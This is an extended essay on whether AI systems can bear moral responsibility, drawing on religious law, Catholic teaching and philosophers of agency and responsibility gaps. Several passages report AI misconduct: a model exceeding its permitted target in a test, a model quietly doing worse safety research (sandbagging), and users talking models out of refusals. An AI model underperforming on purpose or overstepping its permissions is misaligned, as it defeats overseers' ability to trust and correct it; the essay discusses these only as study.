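Islamic law bases responsibility on taklif, the condition of being bound by God's commands. People become bound when they reach maturity with a sound mind, and many theologians add that the message of Islam must have reached them. A well-known saying of the Prophet Muhammad exempts sleepers until they wake, children until they mature and the insane until they recover their reason. In the Quran (33:72), the heavens, the earth and the mountains decline a trust that God offers them, and humanity accepts it. Many commentators understand the trust as moral obligation.

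On this view, people answer for their acts because God has given them commands that they can understand. Classical theologians held that these commands also bind jinn, unseen beings created from fire, so a being need not be human to be accountable. A machine is not bound, because God has given it no commands.

Muslim jurists distinguished being bound by religious duty (taklif) from having to pay for damage. A small child who breaks a neighbour's jar does not sin, but under the Mejelle, the Ottoman civil code completed in 1876, the neighbour can recover the jar's value from the child's property. The code also makes people pay for damage they do directly, even if they did not mean to, and for damage they cause indirectly if they were at fault. Owners owe nothing for harm that their animals do of their own accord, unless the owners were negligent. Taklif therefore shows only that an AI agent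 is not guilty, not who must pay for the harm it causes. A jurist who thinks of the agent as a tool will probably make its user pay, while one who compares it to a stray animal will first ask whether the user was careless.

### Jewish law: courtyards, donkeys and golems

Jewish law normally treats a person's agent as that person, so someone can buy or even marry through an agent. But there is no agency for wrongdoing. If A tells B to steal C's ox and B does it, B is liable, because B should have obeyed God and not A. A is still morally culpable for leading B into wrongdoing. This rule might seem to let the owner of a machine escape liability by blaming the machine.

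Rabbi Daniel Nevins (2019), in *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, argues that an owner cannot shift liability to a machine. The law committee of Judaism's Conservative movement approved his ruling 18 to 0. He relies on a Talmudic discussion of courtyards, which can acquire ownerless property for their owners when it lands inside. If the property turns out to belong to someone else, the courtyard's owner cannot say that the courtyard stole it. According to the sage Ravina, the sender escapes liability only if the agent is itself bound by the law. Rav Sama says the agent must have been able to choose not to act. A courtyard fails both tests, and Nevins thinks a machine does too, so liability stays with the person who sent it.

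Rav Sama's test has become harder to apply since 2019. Nevins wrote that year that machines could not refuse orders within their operating parameters, but chatbots now decline many requests. This may not count as refusing in Rav Sama's sense, because developers trained them to do it. Ravina's test is still easy to apply, because chatbots are not bound by the commandments, whether or not they decline requests.

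The ruling does not settle which human is liable. Nevins considers the designer, the manufacturer, the vendor and the user, and thinks liability should fall on whoever is most responsible for the particular action, perhaps shared with others. Under the law of damages, owners owe more for the harm their animals typically do than for harm from behaviour nobody expected. Sabbath law considers who controls the animal. A man who ploughs is fully liable for the forbidden work because he controls the yoked animal, while a man who loads a donkey is not fully liable because, as the medieval commentator Nahmanides explains, the donkey walks of its own accord.

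Two Israeli rabbis, Yosef Sprung and Yisrael Meir Malka, applied such distinctions to self-driving cars in 2018. They concluded that users should not be liable for accidents they could not have anticipated. Nevins praises their work but calls it limited, partly because they do not consider how engineers might build Jewish principles into the cars.

A 2026 essay in Public Discourse draws a stricter conclusion from the same body of law. The Talmud rules that "a man's fire is his arrow", so a man whose fire spreads must pay for what it burns. The essay infers from this that whoever sets an automaton in motion is responsible for everything it does. In the law Nevins describes, however, someone who lit a fire safely is not fully liable if an unusually strong wind spreads it. If the welfare system made a kind of error that no test had revealed, the office would be fully responsible under the essay's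 reading, but the limits in Nevins's sources might reduce what it owed.

The essayist also discusses the golem, an artificial man made from dust. In the Talmud, Rabbi Zeira speaks to a golem, gets no reply and turns it back to dust. The essayist takes its silence as proof that it could not answer for its actions. A chatbot can produce a fluent justification on request, so it should do better on this test. The essayist replies that chatbots speak only superficially because they have no soul from a Creator, but this makes the argument depend on the soul instead of the ability to reply.

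Another golem story suits AI agents better. Rabbi Elijah of Chełm made a golem that kept growing until he feared it would destroy the world. He destroyed it, and it scratched his face as it fell. The essayist takes the scratch to show that Elijah was responsible for the golem throughout its existence, and that a maker's responsibility grows when he cannot call back what he has sent out. So someone who launches an agent knowing that they may be unable to stop it has more to answer for at launch, even if they can do nothing later.

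### Does the argument need a soul?

The traditions differ most over what would have to change before a machine could answer for itself. The evangelical signatories think no change would be enough. In Islamic theology, God would have to place the machine under obligation. Nevins asks whether a future machine with full moral agency might count as a person responsible for its own conduct, but he says moral agency reflects embodied experience, mortality and guilt.

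The Catholic texts are less consistent. The Vatican writes that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, which suggests it might one day. A few paragraphs later, the same text says without qualification that only the human is truly a moral agent. In a passage quoted by Spirituality & Practice, Leo denies that any computational system, "however sophisticated", can create a conscience that tells good from evil.

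Joshua Hochschild, a Catholic philosopher, notes in the National Catholic Register's *No, AI Isn't Conscious. But Saying So Invites Further Discernment* (2026) that Leo gives no arguments for denying machines an inner life. Hochschild describes three that he could have given:

- **Doctrine.** The Church teaches that God creates each human soul directly, so no engineer can make one. But this does not show that God would never give a soul to a machine. The mathematician Alan Turing made this reply in 1950, when he considered a theological objection to thinking machines.
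- **Philosophy.** Following Aristotle, many Catholic thinkers hold that a human being is a single whole of body and soul, and that the mind's grasp of universal concepts goes beyond anything physical. This argument does not depend on revelation, but it does depend on a disputed account of the mind.
- **Common sense.** Nobody thinks that a thermostat feels the heat. But Hochschild admits that people in the technology industry now have a different common sense, which makes this the weakest of the three.

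Others reject the claim itself. Dmitrijs Kravcenko, in *§99 of Magnifica Humanitas and the Failure of Moral Imagination* (2026), points out that Leo says in paragraph 98 that even developers have only a limited understanding of how AI systems work, then states confidently in paragraph 99 what those systems lack. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger on AI, says in *RTMH* (2026) that Leo is wrong to deny that AIs can think. At the launch, Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported finding states inside AI models that "functionally mirror" joy, fear and grief, and said he did not know what this meant.

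Kravcenko's criticism is fair for some items on Leo's list. A person can know that a language model has no body without understanding its internal workings, but it is much harder to know whether it has experiences. Conservative Catholics drew the opposite lesson. *Magnifica Humanitas, a Missed Opportunity?* (First Things, 2026) praises paragraph 99 but regrets that Leo did not go further and declare it an error or a sin to treat AI as more than a mimic. It also laments that Leo calls simulated friendship "at times genuinely helpful" in the next paragraph.

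Ilia Delio, in *Teilhard de Chardin points to what Pope Leo missed in 'Magnifica Humanitas'* (2026), objects on different theological grounds. She thinks Leo's answer to what it means to be human amounts to "remain", and that this is too small for the Christian tradition. Teilhard, a Jesuit palaeontologist, believed humanity was still evolving. Anyone who agrees has reason to doubt that today's boundary between people and their tools is permanent.

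Most of this dispute is about consciousness, but the argument about responsibility may not depend on it. Dogs feel pain, yet people do not put them on trial for what they do. If AI systems turned out to have feelings, people might owe them better treatment, but that would not mean the systems could answer for their acts. The second premise needs only the narrower claim that AI systems do not judge their own conduct by a standard they accept as binding and have nothing at stake when others judge it. A secular reader can accept this about present systems without taking a view on souls, but the argument then holds only as long as the claim remains true of AI systems. Adding the premise that machines lack souls extends the argument to all future machines, but it then persuades far fewer people.

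### Is some human always to blame?

The argument leaves open the possibility that nobody is to blame for some harms. Its first three steps clear the machine of blame, and under the fourth, people keep whatever responsibility they already had, which may have been very little. Aquinas excuses people whose ignorance was not their fault, and the Catholic texts do not withdraw that excuse when a computer is involved. If the welfare system failed in a way that no reasonable test could have revealed, the developer, the manager and the caseworker might all be blameless, which would leave a responsibility gap.

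The director still has a duty to answer for what happened, and can investigate it, explain it, pay the family what it lost and stop the system from doing it again. The Vatican seems to mean this broader duty when it describes responsibility as care for others and not just accounting for results. Islamic and Jewish jurists had long allowed for payment without guilt, as in the cases of the child's property and the unruly ox.

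Forgetting this distinction can do harm. One commentator quoted by OSV News wants human oversight at key decision points in every AI system, with the overseers morally responsible. In the welfare office, that would put the responsibility on the caseworker, who had sixty files to clear and the least power to change anything. Leo's demand that responsibility be defined at every stage is a better guide, because it also covers the manager who set the target and the developer who designed the screen.

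### Religious reasons and public rules

A government that writes the principle into law must justify it to people of every religion and none. The political philosopher John Rawls argued that citizens deciding constitutional questions or matters of basic justice owe one another reasons that all could reasonably accept. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), he added that people may use religious arguments in political debate at any time, as long as proper political reasons sufficient to support the same conclusion follow in due course. He thought the American civil rights movement met this condition, although Martin Luther King often argued in religious terms.

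A council member could therefore quote Leo against the welfare office's system. She would also need a reason that does not depend on him, such as that an office should not take away a family's income unless someone can explain why and the family can contest the decision.

Jürgen Habermas thought that Rawls asked too much of believers, who may be unable to separate their political convictions from their faith. In *Religion in the Public Sphere* (2006) he lets them argue in purely religious terms in newspapers and public meetings. He requires reasons in language that everyone can understand only inside parliaments, courts and ministries. He wants secular citizens to help translate religious arguments into that language, and to be open to finding truths in them that they have missed. One of his examples is the idea that God made human beings in his own image, which became the secular idea that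 all human beings have equal dignity.

Leo would probably say that his argument needs little translation for non-believers. He quotes Francis's claim that human dignity is a truth "attained by the use of reason and accepted in conscience", and the Vatican treats human rights as common ground with non-believers. He also does not rely on his rank. John Plotz writes in *How I Learned to Fear AI* (2026) that Leo did not claim infallibility and argued "with words and words alone".

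The fourth premise translates easily into secular terms, since few people think an official should be able to avoid questions by buying software. Leo's points about design choices and remedies translate easily too. The claim that machines cannot be responsible also translates if it is limited to present machines. Divine judgement, the created soul and the trust that the mountains declined do not translate, so although they may give a believer strong motives for supporting a law on AI, a court could not cite them to someone who does not share the faith. A law based on the translated argument might need revision if machines changed, as might most laws about technology.

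Harcourt offers a secular basis for the dignity that Leo defends. Drawing on the philosopher Cora Diamond, he finds what is special about humans in how they respond to each other. They give each other names rather than numbers, and they do not regard one another as food. They also treat the dead with solemnity, whereas a robot that has stopped working, he writes, is rubbish. He thinks these responses are part of human biology and come before any theology.

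This may be less secure than he suggests. The First Things essay quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who warns that people cannot help seeing AI systems as sentient. Some users already grieve when a company withdraws a chatbot. If dignity depended only on how people respond, chatbots could gain it if people became attached enough to them. Harcourt can answer that he means responses involving birth, death and vulnerable bodies, which chatbots lack. But then he is relying on facts about human beings as well as on responses to them, much as Leo does.

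If translated reasons are enough, what does the religious version add? In the SSRC's *The Pope's Love Letter to Humanity at the Dawn of AI* (2026), Anna Su argues that the encyclical brings a moral dimension to debates about technology and lends legitimacy to existing criticisms of AI, such as those of biased models and exploitative data practices. That influence depends on what listeners do with it. US Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic who promotes AI, told NBC News that he had read "bits and pieces" of the encyclical and found it profound. He added that moral principles never change but the way people apply them does. An official could agree with all of that without changing a system that leaves the payslips off the caseworker's screen.

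## Whether a machine can be morally responsible

Suppose the welfare office replaces its recommendation system with an AI agent that can open payslips, write to claimants and stop payments without waiting for a caseworker. The agent again confuses the mother with a stranger and stops her money. When she complains, it sends her a clear explanation and an apology. The Vatican would still deny that it is a moral agent, and so would many secular philosophers. They usually argue that it lacks the ability to act for reasons, a grasp of moral reasons, freedom, consciousness, or any way for blame to affect it. Each objection succeeds only if the machine lacks the feature in question and responsibility requires that feature.

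### Acting for reasons

In *Computer systems* (2006), Deborah Johnson takes five conditions from the philosophy of action. An agent must have beliefs, desires and an intention to act. It must do something outwardly, and its internal states must cause and direct what it does. The behaviour must have an effect, and the effect must fall on someone whom it can help or harm. Johnson accepts that computers meet the last four conditions. For example, the welfare agent's internal states lead it to send an instruction, the instruction stops the payment, and a family suffers.

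Johnson argues that computers fail the first condition, chiefly because they never form an intention to act. She explains what an intention adds with the example of John and Jack, who both believe that Mary is about to do something terrible, want to stop her and see a gun. Only John forms the intention to shoot, and he does. Johnson attributes the difference to John's freedom, so her case against computers depends on what freedom is.

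The philosopher Christian List requires less. He counts anything as an agent if it represents the world, has goals and acts on both, which includes animals, robots and companies. Today's AI agents seem to qualify. It would be easier to predict what the welfare agent will do next from its task and the file it is working on than from the billions of numbers inside it.

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, objects that software never acts for a reason, even when it behaves as a considerate person would. A robot that offers to carry someone's shopping is following an instruction and has no wish to help. She adds that people cannot persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only reprogramme it. That was a fair description of most software in 2021, but language models now respond to reasons given in ordinary language. If the mother pointed out that the payslips name an employer she never worked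 for, the agent might well restore her money.

Véliz could reply that the agent merely produces whatever its training made likely after such a message. But a neuroscientist could describe the caseworker's change of mind in similarly mechanical terms, and the caseworker would still have changed her mind because of the mother's point. Present systems probably act for reasons in this thin sense. Véliz's more serious objection is that the agent doesn't care whether the family can pay the rent.

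### Grasping moral reasons

List thinks responsibility requires more than agency. The agent must also be able to judge its options right or wrong and respond to those judgements, and it must have the relevant information and control over its choice. He sees no reason in principle why a machine could not meet these conditions. Functionalists, who define a mental capacity by what it does rather than what it is made of, would agree.

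Véliz doubts that machines could reliably act morally. She argues that a programmer can give a machine only a stand-in for morality, such as a rule against making people cry, and a machine that followed this rule would refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccines, but the rule would still fail in some other case that nobody had thought of. Sparrow (2021) likewise argues in *Why machines cannot be moral* that people who try to build ethics into machines misunderstand what ethics is.

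Current models learn from an enormous range of human writing rather than working from lists like this, and they can easily explain why a child's tears are no reason to withhold a vaccine. Their judgement in unfamiliar cases is uneven, but people can test it, and it has improved.

Good judgement may not be enough for moral responsibility, though. Véliz compares machines with psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent and discuss moral arguments fluently but feel no guilt or sympathy, and so, she concludes, cannot appreciate morality. Courts generally convict psychopaths anyway, and philosophers disagree about whether that is fair, so the comparison does not settle whether machines can be responsible.

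Gogoshin (2024) points out in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* that ordinary people often keep to the speed limit or keep a promise just to avoid blame. But Gogoshin thinks people can also act directly on moral reasons, and often do, while machines can at best imitate this. If that is right, being responsible requires the capacity to act on moral reasons, even if a particular person seldom uses it.

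### The argument that optimising systems cannot respond to norms

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that today's language models could never have such a capacity, however good they became. The argument does not mention consciousness. It concerns what engineers call optimisation, the search for whatever scores highest on some measure, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. To be governed by norms, a system must have some boundaries that it will not trade for any gain. It must also be able to stop when it is about to cross one, even if continuing has the highest expected value.
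2. In an optimising system, the maximising of an objective determines every internal step and every output. Nothing stands outside that process to interrupt it.
3. Such a system puts all values on a single scale, so it will give up any of them for enough of another.
4. It always produces the highest-scoring output, so it never stops because going on is forbidden.
5. An optimising system therefore cannot be governed by norms.
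6. Language models trained on human feedback are optimising systems.
7. So they cannot be governed by norms, and responsibility for what they do stays with people.

The sixth step refers to a common training method. People rank a model's answers, a second model learns from the rankings to give each answer a single score, and training then adjusts the first model to produce higher-scoring answers. In Sarma's hypothetical example, accuracy contributes 100 points and user satisfaction 10, and the system will give up accuracy as soon as doing so yields 101 points of satisfaction. Sarma thinks models flatter their users because of this trade-off and invent facts because they are unable to stop.

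The sixth step is also the weakest, because it confuses training with use. Training does maximise a score. But once the welfare agent is at work, nobody awards it points. It calculates how probable each possible next piece of text is, and the software selects one, often with some randomness. Sarma writes that outputs are "derived from reward maximization", which is true of their history. The second step needs something much stronger, namely that maximising determines each output as the system runs. (Some systems do generate several answers and submit the one that a scoring model rates highest, and the argument fits those better.)

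Sarma uses this same distinction to answer the objection that people are optimisers too, since natural selection favoured whatever helped their ancestors to reproduce. Evolution, Sarma argues, built the mechanisms of the mind, but these mechanisms do not use reproductive success when they operate. Likewise, a trained network does not use its training score when it runs. If selection by a single measure left people able to refuse some acts whatever the reward, training on a single measure could leave a network able to do so too.

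Sarma also points out that users can sometimes talk models out of a refusal with a cleverly worded prompt, which suggests that the refusal was only a strong preference. This is good evidence that many trained refusals are shallow. But people give way under pressure too, and Sarma treats that as a lapse by someone who could have stopped. Only the disputed claim about how models work justifies treating a machine's failure differently.

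Newer systems may also be better at keeping to limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48% of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI adds in public use, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Sarma would call this a well-trained preference. One test cannot prove that it is more than that, though no finite test could prove this of a person either.

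Sarma's first step is doubtful too. A strict utilitarian thinks a large enough benefit could justify any act, and so accepts no boundary of the kind Sarma requires, yet people would still blame a strict utilitarian for murder. Sarma also leaves open whether a system that combined an optimising core with another kind of component could respond to norms. The argument does not show that language models cannot respond to norms, though its failure is no evidence that they can.

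### Freedom

Johnson considers a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them and improves its technique as it goes. Eventually neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. She still denies that it acts alone, because it learns the way its designer programmed it to. The people who made and launched it took a risk with something they did not fully understand.

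She admits some computers may be non-deterministic, meaning that their earlier states do not fix what they do next. She sees no way to know whether this resembles human freedom, which she calls somewhat mysterious. Language models already pick words with a little randomness, and hardly anyone would call them free because of it. Many philosophers, known as compatibilists, hold that people can be responsible even if everything they do has prior causes, as long as they can understand and act on reasons. If they are right, a machine that could do this would not need any further kind of freedom to be responsible.

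*Intelligent Machines, Collectives, and Moral Responsibility* argues that a machine may choose its actions, but that its designers settled the beliefs and desires behind the choice, so it should be excused from responsibility just as a person would be if someone had secretly manipulated them. This argument fits a system whose makers specified its goals in detail. It fits the surname error less well, because nobody built that tendency in. The paper also accepts that future designers might have too little influence for the excuse to apply.

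Parents also shape their children's beliefs and desires, and List notes that people do not normally hold parents responsible for what their adult children do. But parents lose most of their influence as a child grows up, while an AI company can retrain a model whenever it dislikes how the model behaves. This power gives the company a continuing responsibility of its own, whether or not the model can also be responsible.

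### Consciousness

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no experiences. Véliz imagines a moral zombie, which gives to charity, betrays its friends and apologises without feeling anything. She argues that it could not be a moral agent. To act for moral reasons, an agent must value things, and only a being that feels can value anything. The agent must also understand what hurting others does to them, which requires some experience of pain. A machine without feelings might have "values" only in the sense of a list of weighted items.

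She claims that people draw on their own sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, to imagine what their acts will do to others. She does not require them to have felt every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour.

Companies are a difficult case for her view. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, killing almost two hundred people, and the inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company that ran it. A company has no feelings, but people blamed this one, and List thinks companies can deserve blame. A well-organised company has procedures for deciding what it may do and acting on the decision, and outsiders can challenge it with reasons. He argues that if committees can give a company these abilities, software might give them to a machine.

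*Intelligent Machines, Collectives, and Moral Responsibility* treats companies as an exception because they depend on human persons. That seems right about every company so far. A ferry company takes a complaint seriously because somebody who works there understands what it is to drown or to lose a child. List's comparison shows that the thing people blame need not be an individual human being, but it does not show that this thing could contain no human beings.

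Nobody has established whether current AI systems feel anything. Véliz puts the burden of proof on those who think they do, and suspects that feeling may require a biological body. If she is right that responsibility requires sentience, anyone unsure whether a model is sentient should not be certain that it cannot be responsible.

### What blaming a machine would achieve

*Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* argues that praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel emotions like pride and shame. Véliz agrees, and says locking a robot in a cell would be "mere staging" because the robot doesn't value its freedom.

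Gogoshin asks what blame is for. Philosophers have proposed that it deters wrongdoing, teaches people to notice moral reasons, invites remorse, protests against a wrong, or adjusts a damaged relationship. Blaming the welfare agent serves most of these purposes poorly. It has no salary to lose, and an engineer can correct it without blaming it. If the mother writes it an angry letter, it may reply with a full apology and make the same mistake in the next file, unless someone changes the system or saves her letter where the agent will consult it. Her protest can still serve a purpose, mainly because other people may hear it.

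Gogoshin concludes that blaming machines would be ineffective, and that this is no great loss because blame works badly among people too. Managers at Toyota once punished individual workers for faults on the assembly line, and workers hid small problems until they became large ones. Quality rose after the company began to value reports of faults and look for causes in the system. Gogoshin wants the people with a legitimate stake in an AI system to control it in advance, by approving its use only once they know what it does and how often it fails.

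This is sound advice for the welfare office, which needs its caseworkers to report mistakes, but it is less convincing for the manager who ignored the warning or a developer that saves money by selling a faulty product. Toyota stopped punishing workers who reported faults, which is different from excusing people who conceal them. Someone still has to answer if the office switches the agent on without the approval that Gogoshin recommends.

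A person can deserve blame even if it doesn't influence them. People blame unrepentant criminals and the dead, for example. But these are exceptions, because blame does influence most people some of the time. It is much harder to see the point of blaming a kind of thing that blame never influences.

### Agency without responsibility

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, avoid most of these questions by separating moral agency from responsibility. They defend a "mind-less morality", in which a moral agent needs no free will, feelings or mental states. It must respond to its surroundings, change its own state without an outside prompt, and change the rules by which its state changes. The agent is morally good if all its actions stay within a chosen threshold and evil if any of them violates that threshold.

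Suppose the welfare agent's threshold is that it never stops one person's payments based on evidence about someone else. When it stops the mother's payments, it becomes evil in this sense, even though it meant no harm and nobody can fairly blame it. Calling it evil at least identifies a source of harm that the office should repair or switch off.

Véliz replies that identifying a moral agent is pointless without also treating it as responsible, because morality consists of judging conduct. Their dispute is partly about the word "evil". An inspector can identify a dangerous machine without calling it evil, and the word invites people to feel about software the way they feel about villains.

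Johnson calls computers moral entities, because designers make them to behave in certain ways and this affects what people do, but she does not call them moral agents. A landmine that kills a child years after a war acts on its own in one sense, but someone designed it to explode under pressure and someone else buried it. She would have investigators examine the designer, the device and the user together. In the welfare case, they would ask why the developer built an agent that could stop payments on a name match, what the agent did, and why the office gave it that power.

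List proposes that, where much is at stake, regulators should allow an autonomous system only if it is fit to be held responsible or someone else takes on its responsibilities. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, objects that requiring AI to be moral is too onerous. List's second condition is easier to meet, because the director could accept responsibility for the agent without anyone having to settle what the agent is.

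### Refusals that resemble conscience

Véliz wrote that even a chess program could shut itself off in protest if it were a moral agent and objected to its work. AI companies now train models to do something similar. Anthropic trains its Claude models using a constitution, published in January 2026, under which Claude can act as a conscientious objector. It may decline tasks it judges sufficiently unethical, even if Anthropic asks for them. But it must object openly, for example by raising concerns or declining to take part. Anthropic rules out deception, sabotage, deliberately poor work, and resistance to being shut down or retrained.

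OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. An employee who did this might have a genuine scruple but would be a poor conscientious objector, because nobody could question a refusal they did not know about. The finding does not establish that the doubts came from a conscience, since the model may have learned both to express doubts and to do poor work from human writing in which the two often go together.

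Training alone cannot disqualify a machine from moral responsibility, because people also acquire their consciences from others, as Huckleberry Finn did from a slave-owning town. A better test is whether a model refuses to do something because of its own judgement about the act. Suppose the welfare agent refuses to stop a payment and writes that the payslips may belong to someone else. An investigator could give it the same file, but with the address and employer on the payslips matching the claimant's. If it still refused and gave the same reason, that reason would not have caused the refusal.

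Conscience also applies to past actions. An agent with a conscience should recognise its own mistakes and report them without waiting for a complaint, and it should behave the same way when it has no sign that anyone is checking. Researchers can test all of this, at least roughly. They cannot yet test whether the agent experiences its judgement as binding or just behaves as if it did, and for Aquinas and Newman this binding quality makes conscience more than an opinion.

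Anthropic lets Claude object but forbids it to resist correction, much as Newman's priest had to obey his conscience and accept the pope's punishment. But the pope could only punish the priest, whereas Anthropic could retrain Claude until it no longer objected. Anthropic has a good reason to keep this power, because it may have trained Claude badly. Still, if Anthropic can rewrite Claude's conscience, that conscience would not give the public much independent protection against the company.

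### Whom ordinary people blame

Ordinary people are willing to blame machines. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) ran two experiments with 200 participants each, using cases adapted from real bail decisions. Participants rated how far eight kinds of responsibility applied to humans and AI systems doing the same job. They blamed the AI about as much as the human and expected both to justify their decisions, but they assigned the human more responsibility of the kinds that concern present and future duties.

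Some people are uncomfortable making moral judgements about machines. Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (2019), in *AI in the Sky*, asked people about a missile strike on a terrorist compound that would put a child's life at risk. They found that 72% were comfortable making moral judgements about an AI that faced this choice, but only 51% about an autonomous drone.

According to Gogoshin, other studies have found that people explain human behaviour by reasons and computer behaviour by causes. Some participants who blame a machine may therefore mean only that it caused the harm, as when a driver blames the brakes.

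People who blame a machine may also blame the humans involved less. Kneer and Stuart (2021), in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, told 347 participants about an AI system that risked poisoning people by using a new fertiliser, and varied how sophisticated the system was. Participants were more willing to blame a more sophisticated system and to say that it knew about the risk. The results suggest that some of this blame shifted to the system from its human user.

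Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked participants about fatal accidents in cars that a person and a machine controlled together. When only one of them made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

In all these experiments, participants read short invented or adapted stories, mostly about systems much cruder than today's, and none of the participants had lost any money, so their answers may not predict how a real claimant would react. But Véliz fears that blaming algorithms will let the people behind them escape blame, and Kneer and Stuart's result gives her some support. A mother who receives a fluent apology from the welfare agent may become angrier with the agent and less angry with the manager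 who never opened the warning.

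## Whether harm by AI can leave no one responsible

If the welfare agent cannot deserve blame, a person still might. In the original case, the manager deserved blame for leaving a warning unopened. The question is harder without that fault. Suppose the developer tests the agent thoroughly and finds no problem with names, and the office gives its staff enough time to check a sample of files. The agent keeps learning from the results of its decisions. Few people in this city happen to appeal when it has matched payslips to a claimant by name alone, so it gradually comes to rely on that match. No test covered this, and nobody notices until the mother has gone eleven weeks without money. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is to blame in such a case, and about how much it matters if no one is.

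### Matthias on machines that learn

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose between alternatives in the light of them.
2. Some machines change the rules they act on while they are in use, in response to surroundings that nobody can fully predict.
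3. So neither the maker nor the operator of such a machine can predict or control everything it does.
4. Some of the harm it does is therefore harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible.
5. Society will not give up these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
6. So society must find some way of dealing with the gap, in morality and in law.

Matthias uses the operating manual to explain control. Operators learn from a manual what a machine will do, so control, and with it responsibility, passes from the maker to them. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to a house, the user is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. Nobody can write such a manual for a machine whose behaviour depends on what happens to it after the sale.

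One of his examples is a lift that keeps adjusting to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but not that the lift will never strand anyone while it learns, because it learns by trial and error and will inevitably make some errors.

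The weakest step is from the third premise to the fourth. The manufacturer could not have predicted this particular wait, but it could have predicted that some people would wait too long. Matthias replies that a statistic is no guarantee against error and so does not help to assign responsibility. But people often act responsibly or irresponsibly based on statistics. A drug company that knows its product will harm one patient in a thousand, but not which one, still has to decide whether to sell the drug and whom to warn. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without advertising their dangers. He treats this as a separate point, but most of the replies to him are based on it.

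Most of today's language models do not keep adjusting their internal numbers while people use them, as the learning systems he had in mind do. But their behaviour is still hard to predict, because they respond to documents, web pages and saved notes that their developers never saw.

### Sparrow on weapons that choose their targets

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft, directed by AI, that knowingly bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It may have calculated that guarding them would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow argues that nobody could fairly stand trial for what the aircraft did:

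1. Fighting a just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. Unless the programmers were negligent, it is unfair to hold them responsible for choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. It is unfair to hold the commanding officer responsible for targets that the weapon really chose for itself.
4. The machine cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.
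5. There is no other candidate.
6. So it is unethical to use such weapons in war.

Matthias and Sparrow both argue that loss of control excuses people because it would be unfair to hold them responsible for what they cannot control. Matthias concludes that society has a problem to solve, whereas Sparrow concludes with a prohibition. They differ because of Sparrow's first premise, which he bases on respect for the enemy. He writes that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin.

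Sparrow accepts that officers are responsible when artillery shells land off target, because they took that risk in giving the order to fire. He thinks this rule still applies to existing weapons, which are similar enough to artillery, but not to a weapon that has ends of its own and chooses targets in the light of them. He expects that, for the foreseeable future, such weapons will not be responsible for what they do either. He compares them to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not control them, but too immature to bear responsibility.

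The child soldier example can support the opposite conclusion. According to *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, most people would hold the officer responsible if a child soldier killed civilians, even though the officer could not control the child. Sparrow could reply that the officer did something terrible by arming a child at all, whereas switching on a well-tested machine need not be wrong in itself. That seems right, so the dispute depends on whether the decision to use the machine was reasonable.

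### Four gaps, and a desire to punish

Both arguments concern blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that AI can also weaken three other kinds of responsibility.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in the welfare office |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who can fairly take the blame | No reasonable test would have revealed what the agent learned |
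| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | The caseworker cannot tell the mother why the office believed the payslips were hers |
| Public accountability | A public body's ability to explain its decisions to a forum | The director refers the council committee to the developer, which says that the design is a trade secret |
| Active responsibility | People who see that they have a duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to do it | The engineers think their job is finished when the agent passes its tests |

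The gaps also have different causes. Unpredictable software contributes to the culpability gap, but the gap in public accountability comes largely from the way governments organise their work, and it can arise even with software that does not learn. Officials who met claimants in person used to have considerable discretion, much of which has passed to the programmers who turn legislation into software and the analysts who handle the data, who often work for private companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes contractors who could not or would not explain errors in the systems some American states used to allocate welfare.

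Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, objects to grouping such different problems under one name, because a remedy for one may not help with another. If the developer opened its records to the committee, the director could explain the decision, but there might still be nobody to blame for it. This is a good reason to keep the gaps apart. Listing them is also useful, because the office could act on the last three through its contracts and training, even if it could do nothing about the first.

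The mother may still want somebody to suffer for what happened. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), predicts that this desire will often go unsatisfied. People who are harmed look for a culprit, and robots will cause more and more harm. The robots do not deserve punishment, and often their makers will not either, because the makers neither intended the harm nor were reckless about it. Danaher cites experiments by Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley in which people punished in proportion to blameworthiness, even when they said they favoured deterrence.

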